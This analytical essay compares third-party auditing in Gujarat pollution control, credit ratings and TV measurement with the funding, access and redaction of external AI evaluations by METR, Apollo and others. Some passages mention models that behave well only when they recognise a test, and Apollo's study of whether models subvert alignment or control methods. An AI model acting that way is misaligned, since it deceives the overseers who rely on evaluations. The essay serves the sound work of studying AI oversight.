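Economists have tried this combination on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year experiment, which they ran with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the regulator.

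The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

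The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
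- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that had stayed in it. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 per cent of these plants as just within the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of the plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

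The new system cut those false reports by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it was randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee. This is good evidence that the incentives mattered, and that the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

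Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. The condition above suggests that random assignment alone would have been too weak. Skipping the fieldwork saved an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant. If the 20 per cent chance of a back-check was also the chance of being caught, honesty was more profitable only if an auditor expected to lose more than 130,000 rupees, or about three audit fees, when caught. Pay for accuracy probably helped too, because reported pollution jumped when it was introduced at the start of the second year.

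More frequent government inspections had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers' report on the project, describes doubling inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

Some parts of the experiment would be easier to copy in AI evaluation than others. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model, much as the colleges sampled the same chimneys. It is harder to back-check a judgement that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous aims. Gujarat's regulator also had power over the plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. More honest reports on AI may have less effect if nobody can act on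 them.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating provides evidence because the industry changed who paid. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and borrowers with better grades pay less interest. Investors used to pay for these grades. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

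*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the grades Moody's and S&P gave to corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher grades than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Grades rose only on bonds where S&P had a larger conflict of interest, because the bonds were likely to bring in higher fees or their issuers had more to gain from a good grade.

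Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same period and argues that issuers share more information with an agency they pay. After the change, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ratings. On this reading, some of the rise in ratings came from better information. Leniency may also have contributed, since an agency can know more about a client and still rate it slightly too high. The same trade-off exists in AI, where the developer has most of the information that an evaluator needs.

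The arrangement did more damage when issuers could shop around. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top grade for a bundle of mortgages from one agency could take the bundle to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Investors relied on the agencies' grades and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

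Having investors pay for credit ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants gave a company higher ratings when an important client of the rating agency had invested in it, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's own investors were sophisticated, presumably because they were more likely to notice. An AI evaluator paid by the developer's customers might be biased in similar ways. A firm that has just spent millions on a model doesn't want it to score badly, while a firm negotiating a discount might.

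### Why broadcasters pay for ratings they dislike

The measured party also appears to pay for American television ratings. According to Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing*, Nielsen earned $2.5 billion from measurement in 2021. Some network owners paid it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while advertising buyers paid tens of millions at most. These are executives' estimates and don't give an exact percentage, but they leave little doubt that broadcasters supply most of the revenue. Brad Adgate, a media consultant, told Digiday that networks make money from the ratings and that Nielsen "charges them accordingly".

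Stations and networks are valuable customers of Nielsen, yet they have complained for decades that it undercounts their viewers, as Poynter (2019) noted when CBS was threatening to leave for Comscore. Some of the complaints were justified. Fortune (2022) reported that Nielsen had admitted its figures were 1 to 6 per cent below the true totals for a period. The Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), the networks' trade body, estimated that this error cost them between $1.6 billion and $2.3 billion in advertising, and that a separate undercount of viewing in places such as bars and restaurants cost them another $700 million. Nielsen neither confirmed nor disputed the estimates.

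The leniency condition helps explain why the networks' money bought so little favour. Nielsen takes 85 to 90 per cent of a national market worth $1.5–2 billion a year, according to PPC Land's account of a study commissioned by the Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement (CIMM, 2026). If a network will renew whether or not it likes the figures, *a* and *b* are both close to one, so their difference is close to zero. Nielsen then gains little from leniency, just as it gains little from spending more on accuracy. Networks also compete with each other, so each would prefer a rise in its own ratings alone to a rise in everyone's. Advertisers, too, would object to inflated figures.

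The argument continued when Nielsen began adding device data to its panel. In The Current's *TV networks see historic ratings drops under Nielsen Big Data + Panel* (2025), the VAB said ratings among people aged 25 to 54 had fallen 18 per cent across 158 networks. Nielsen called the analysis "seriously flawed and manipulated" and said the VAB had pulled the data incorrectly.

Nielsen's contracts forbid customers to compare its figures directly with a rival's, so the VAB ran blind tests using data from VideoAmp and Comscore. For cable channels, the rivals' ratings were 67 per cent higher than Nielsen's and within 2 per cent of each other, which is some evidence that Nielsen's ratings were too low. But for broadcast networks, the two rivals differed by 18 per cent. Both also need to win networks' business, and a challenger is more likely to be hired if its figures please the customer. This gives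 them an incentive to report high ratings that Nielsen mostly lacks.

Customers' multi-year contracts with Nielsen expire at different times, as The Current has also reported, which makes it even harder for them to switch together. The CIMM study concluded that the market could pay for at least two full services. A second service would give networks more leverage over Nielsen when it makes mistakes. But it would also let networks shop for ratings, and advertisers would have reason to suspect any network that switched to the service that gave it higher ratings.

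### Who pays for AI evaluations

AI developers do most of their testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

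The 68 per cent is based on a count of evaluations that isn't weighted by importance, so a benchmark run that takes an afternoon counts as much as a month-long investigation. The mapping also depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments. Still, it shows that outside testing is the smaller part of the evidence developers publish, and that few organisations carry it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, together with a few government agencies.

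Some evaluators work for developers under contract. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists paid and unpaid collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluating models for Google DeepMind and xAI and developing FrontierMath for OpenAI. Epoch says it seeks full editorial control over anything publishable and charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Its diversified investment portfolio also includes semiconductor and AI shares. These disclosures let readers take the conflicts of interest into account, but the page gives no prices for the work, so outsiders can't calculate how much income Epoch would lose if a client left.

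The law may make paid evaluation much more common. Starting in 2028, an Illinois statute quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) will require large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its safety rules. Developers will choose their own auditors, as companies did under Gujarat's old system.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its income comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it discloses in its reports any conflict of interest it has been unable to remove.

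METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text. Free tokens don't pay salaries, but an evaluator that had to buy them would need to raise the money elsewhere. In the leniency condition, *V* includes the value of the tokens and of continued access to unreleased models. METR has therefore made *V* smaller but not zero, and developers still decide whether to renew the tokens and the access.

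Refusing fees is also expensive. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that it needs people who might otherwise join the leading AI companies, so it has to compete with them for staff. METR must cover those salaries with donations, while the companies can use revenue and investment.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding for outside evaluators is concentrated in a small set of recurring sources, more than chance would produce. Epoch is an especially concentrated case. Its page lists about $50 million in large donations with stated amounts since 2022. Almost $48 million of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026.

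An organisation with one main donor has little protection if that donor changes its mind. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter essay, cites the tax filings of Redwood Research, which studies methods for keeping AI systems under control. Redwood reported revenue of about $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It kept operating in 2024 by drawing on its savings, with expenses of $2.9 million. The essay says the reason for the drop in revenue is unclear. A large grant may have been meant to last several years, which would make the drop less alarming.

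### Charity money from AI investors

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators funded by fixed grants from charities are much less independent of the AI companies they examine than they seem. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published an open letter asking AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman, wealthy people who invested in AI companies also fund the charities that support many of these evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

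He gives the example of Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work on AI risk. The newsletter essay adds that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The essay reports finding no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants.

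Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks the public would immediately see a conflict if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid the people inspecting oil companies. He expects defenders to answer that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He says these answers concern individuals, but he objects to the structure and how it looks from outside.

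The evaluators' published policies address part of this concern. METR bans gifts from employees of frontier companies, which closes the most direct route from a developer's payroll to METR's budget. METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding helps it choose its research and keep that research accurate. Its donors are also more varied than Epoch's, so it could more easily do without any one of them. But the policy as stated covers companies and their employees, so it doesn't exclude the donor Bak-Coleman is worried about, an outside investor who owns part of a developer.

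His post documents relationships but doesn't compare evaluators' findings with an independent measurement, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, so it can't show that the money has changed any result. A donor's shares would lead to leniency only if the donor were less likely to make a grant after a harsh report, or if the evaluator believed so. A donor who gives out of fear of catastrophe might instead reward alarming reports. The experiment on investor-paid ratings found bias in both directions, depending on the client's position, and many donors in AI safety have interests in both directions because they own shares in the companies and also fear the technology.

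SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores companies on their safety practices, is an example of how hard it is to tell from outside whether funding affects an evaluator's scores. According to the newsletter essay, its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times. The ranking might reflect favour, or Anthropic might have better practices, and the lowered scores count somewhat against favour.

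Funders probably have more influence over which evaluations exist than over what those evaluations find. If a handful of donors mostly care about catastrophic risks, evaluators of those risks will find it easier to raise money than evaluators of errors in welfare decisions, for example. The public would then get a lopsided picture even if every report were honest. A wider range of funders would reduce this imbalance, which better rules on conflicts of interest would not affect.

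### A common fund

Developers could be required to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund of this kind for independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates. Their own organisations include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, which work in the field the fund would support.

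An earlier plan, Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), relied more on goodwill. It suggested that leading developers contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund, or roughly $10–50 million each for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. The fund would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would start the fund. If contributions are voluntary, developers can stop paying when they dislike the results, so the fund, rather than the evaluator, would depend on them to renew its funding.

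Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law. Frontier companies would pay in advance on a sliding scale based on the expected work, and companies that use AI built by others would join later. A fund administrator with its own governing body would collect the money, and no developers or evaluators would sit on that body.

Evaluators would bid for work by submitting plans for conducting the assessment. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest, would discard unqualified bids before comparing costs. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or choose competitively. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

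The administrator would pay at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection, the delivery of evidence that others can inspect, and the final report. The evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow its plan or justify any changes. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable finding or for discovering more failures. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not easily reward the ones it liked. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

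Like the Gujarat system, the fund separates paying for an evaluator from choosing one, but it differs in two ways that could matter. Gujarat assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a flat fee, while the fund would allow competitive bids. Evaluators who bid low to win may then do less work, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system, unless the committee is good at spotting bids too low to cover the planned work. The second difference is that Gujarat eventually paid auditors for accuracy, whereas the fund would pay evaluators for completing the plan and rely on later quality reviews to steer work towards the better ones. That is sensible where there is no correct result to check against, but for ordinary benchmarks the reserve could pay for enough repeat tests to support an accuracy bonus.

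Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing bodies, none of which is a complete model. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, shows that compulsory fees can work. The law requires companies and broker-dealers to pay them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, oversees the board's budget. But the fees fund the board, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that when Congress created the board in 2002, three former chairmen of the Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

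The Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm done by air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate research and review committees assess its projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. Because both sponsors pay and their interests often conflict, neither can easily claim that the other has bought the result. An AI fund with some public money might gain the same advantage, though a government that wants its own country's developers to succeed may balance industry's influence less well than an environmental regulator does.

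Meta used a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially gave the trust $130 million to cover six years and can't take the money back. The trust also holds the board members' contracts. This arrangement protects members from dismissal after an unwelcome decision, but the board itself is less secure because the money runs out and it depends on Meta to add more.

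A compulsory fund would avoid that dependence, but developers could still influence it. They could lobby whoever approves the fees to keep the budget small. They could also shape the work early, because Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on the request for bids, though not vote on the awards. Repeated objections to a strict evaluator might also make the committee reluctant to choose it again, even if they all failed. *a* would then be larger than *b* again.

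The shortage of experts adds to the risk. People who understand frontier models well enough to sit on the committee will often have worked for a developer or hope to. Recusal deals with a member's known ties to one company, but it can't do much about a general sympathy for the industry. A specialised test, in biology for instance, may also have only one qualified evaluator, leaving the committee nobody to rotate. That evaluator would have little reason to be lenient, since it would get the work anyway, but like Nielsen it could do the job slowly or badly with little to fear.

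The fund could become too powerful. Today, an evaluator that loses one developer's business can look for work from another. But if nearly all paid work came from the fund, *V* would be almost the evaluator's entire income, and the people who controlled the allocation committee could reward leniency across the industry. Independent charities would still be useful, because they could pay for a test that the committee had refused to commission.

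## Who controls access to what is measured

An evaluator with secure funding still needs access to what it measures, and the company being measured often controls that access. A company that dislikes a measurement can criticise the method, which gives the evaluator a chance to reply or improve it. If the company also controls the data or accounts the evaluator needs, it can stop the work without criticising the method.

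### How Google stopped Barb's YouTube ratings

In July 2025 Barb, owned by British broadcasters and advertising agencies, began reporting how many people watched each of 200 YouTube channels on television sets. It had reported total YouTube viewing since November 2021. Kantar Media, which organises the panel of homes, identified the videos by matching their sound and used router meters in those homes to confirm that they came from YouTube, according to NewscastStudio's *Google issues cease-and-desist over YouTube channel viewing metrics*. The service left out live streams, very short videos and anything watched on a phone or computer.

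YouTube dropped its Barb subscription in the days before the launch. The early results were awkward for a company trying to win television advertising. The Media Leader's *Google hands cease-and-desist letter over YouTube measurement* reported that in each of the first seven weeks, 12 to 14 of the top 20 channels seemed to be aimed at young children. In one week the official Peppa Pig channel came first with 758,000 viewers. MrBeast, the world's most-subscribed YouTuber, reached 319,000, about as many as *The Yorkshire Auction House* on the minor channel Really. Barb's figures for YouTube as a whole were much more flattering, and showed that it had overtaken all the BBC's channels combined in the number of people who watched for at least three minutes on any device.

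In January 2026 Google, which owns YouTube, sent cease-and-desist letters to Barb and Kantar. It accused them of breaking the terms of service for YouTube's API, through which outside software requests YouTube's data. Google objected to how Kantar had used that data to attribute viewing to individual creators. Barb and Kantar suspended their service.

Kantar's meters could still pick up the sound in panel homes, but Google objected to the step that linked a viewing session to a creator. Without that step, Barb could report how much YouTube people watched, but not whose videos.

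Google may have doubted the numbers too. PPC Land cites people familiar with the matter who said that the company did not consider the numbers representative. That objection would have been reasonable for smaller channels. MrBeast's 319,000 viewers were 0.5 per cent of the population, or about 80 people on a panel of 16,000. For a simple random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 70,000 viewers either way. An estimate of 30,000 viewers for a smaller channel would be based on seven or eight panellists.

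Barb could have answered a complaint about sampling by averaging several weeks together or leaving out the smallest channels, but improving its statistics couldn't answer the legal claim.

Lindsey Clay, chief executive of the broadcasters' trade body Thinkbox, said YouTube wanted television's reputation but "goes legal" to avoid the same scrutiny. Thinkbox's owners compete with YouTube for advertising, so they had an interest in embarrassing it. Advertisers, who had given the service mixed reviews, were milder. Simon Michaelides of their association, ISBA, said he was disappointed and hoped for a resolution. ISBA also runs Origin, one of the services that YouTube does allow to measure advertising on its platform.

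Google lets other companies, including Nielsen and Ipsos, measure YouTube, but it chooses which ones. Under its Measurement Program, YouTube vetted measurement companies and gave badges to those that met its standards, which included compliance with Google's policies. YouTube scheduled the programme to end on 4 August 2026 and moved its partners to the general terms for its API.

Barb confirmed on 28 January 2026 that it had paused the channel ratings. The Desk's *Google issues legal threat against Barb, Kantar Media over YouTube measurement* reported that lawyers were assessing Google's claims and that nobody had filed a complaint in court. No judge therefore had to decide whether Barb and Kantar had broken any terms. The Desk also said the dispute was over an agreement signed the previous summer, while the other reports mention only the terms of service. It noted that YouTube's chief executive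 was meanwhile citing Nielsen's figures to claim that YouTube led American streaming.

### What evaluators can see, and who can refuse

AI evaluators need more than one kind of data from the developers whose systems they measure. Each further level of access lets evaluators answer questions they couldn't answer with the previous one, and gives the developer something else to withhold.

Anyone who pays for an account can test a released model, but the developer can still refuse access under its terms of service. These terms commonly forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which researchers have to try if they want to know whether the safeguards work. The developer can then suspend the account or threaten to sue. Nielsen similarly uses contracts to limit criticism by banning comparisons of its figures with a rival's.

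In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a "safe harbour" in which developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and trusted third parties such as universities would help decide who qualifies. A criminal looking for a weakness can behave much like a researcher, so someone has to screen them, and a developer that does this alone can exclude its critics. A voluntary promise is also easier to cancel than a legal protection, and neither would give anyone access to a model that the company has not released.

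A developer can give outsiders early access to a model by sharing a checkpoint, a version saved during development. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and says the testers use their own methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as having tested early checkpoints of o3. For GPT-5, outside tests covered offensive hacking, planning of laboratory work and deception, among other risks. Such testers can find a dangerous ability before the model is released to the public, but they can't insist that the developer invite them or give them enough time.

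External evaluators may also get access to a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems such as an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release, and it could do harm inside the company during that time. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on developers hiring Apollo.

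Evaluators can learn more from a model's chain of thought, the text it produces before it answers, and from the numerical activity inside it than from its answers alone. For example, if a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its chain of thought may reveal this even when its answer doesn't. Developers control this access unless they have published the model's weights.

Developers have a security reason to be careful about giving outsiders access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. Each outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another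 place they could be stolen from. A developer can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on its own premises and machines, so the risk is a better argument for controlling how evaluators work than for keeping them out.

Many safety claims concern what a company does, and testing the model can't confirm them. To check these claims, an evaluator needs the company's internal surveys, training data, logs and incident reports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the automation of research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to establish much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

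Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher true figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate, but readers of the public version alone could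 not see how close the estimate was to two.

In interviews, staff can explain what the records mean. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more because of AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's speed-up. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can prepare experiments 12 times faster and still wait weeks for a training run. Either the company or the employee can refuse an interview, and an employee who agrees may still be careful about what the employer will hear.

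Evaluators can learn much that is never made public. METR has said that earlier arrangements required it to submit some reports to companies for approval. It dropped that condition in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies supplied their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and could ask METR to remove non-public information. They could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of that information.

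An industry can look safer than it is if companies leave an assessment unannounced. Suppose ten companies join and two have a serious problem. If one of those two leaves unannounced, the report will describe nine companies, one of which has the problem. Even if everything in the report is true, readers would conclude that 11 per cent of the companies had a serious problem when the figure was 20 per cent.

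### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by Anthropic's account, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep a pledge worded that way by allowing only a short visit and very little access to its records.

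According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, along with roughly the same access to internal tools as its risk assessment teams have. It encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them.

Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and more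 limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

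Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access is "scoped", meaning limited to what the agreement covers. It has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work.

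In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He still welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to invite evaluators. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. An evaluator without the right to discuss limits on its access might have had to publish an inconclusive report and let readers assume it had looked everywhere and found nothing.

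### What METR saw and what it could publish

The most informative test of such access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If each model helps to build the next one faster, outsiders have less time to find a problem in one model before a more capable one replaces it.

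METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts of a future model's performance, but it could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

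Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

Anthropic has its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Readers can examine part of the reasoning behind this estimate, but internal models were important to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and otherwise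 no change of pace.

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores, but the result also depends on choices about the analysis. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Across that range, ten years of progress at the old rate would take between about nine years and about three and a half. It is therefore unclear from the index alone whether much has changed, and METR also relied on other evidence when it judged that the rate had roughly doubled.

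METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. An outsider who suspects that a shortage of computing power will soon end the acceleration can't see how METR addressed that possibility.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. This defence has some merit, because if the danger is that AI is advancing too quickly, publishing ways to speed it up could make the danger worse. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead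 would make the same redactions and could give the same reason.

METR had some protection against a misleading result because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. In October 2025, METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). This time, as Brinsa notes, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

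Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the assessment. The terms it announced in October, two months after the work began, refer to narrow categories instead. Those terms might have let METR publish more, although a category such as model architecture could still cover much of what a competitor would want to know.

Before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a verdict without evidence is not enough. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions as well. If evaluators publish their evidence, other people can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly one. Companies could also copy each other's safety methods, which they struggle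 to share in private for social and legal reasons.

The November assessment fell short of Cotra's standard, although METR didn't choose the redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report. Legislators could then read it, but few could judge the analysis without expert help. Anthropic could instead let a second evaluator read the unredacted version under the same duty of confidentiality and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. That would test METR's judgement without giving competitors anything new.

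### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which Bak-Coleman criticised over its members' funding, sets out what evaluators should ask for. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they were partly proposing their own terms of employment. The five conditions are:

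- Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep full editorial control. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
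- The developer can't retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering result, either in court or through its funding.
- Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with the relevant staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to meeting the last condition than OpenAI's pilots do, because METR's access is based on that of Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI's pilots offer more variety, with four organisations involved. Accenture is a doubtful choice under the Forum's rule on other business, because it and Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025.

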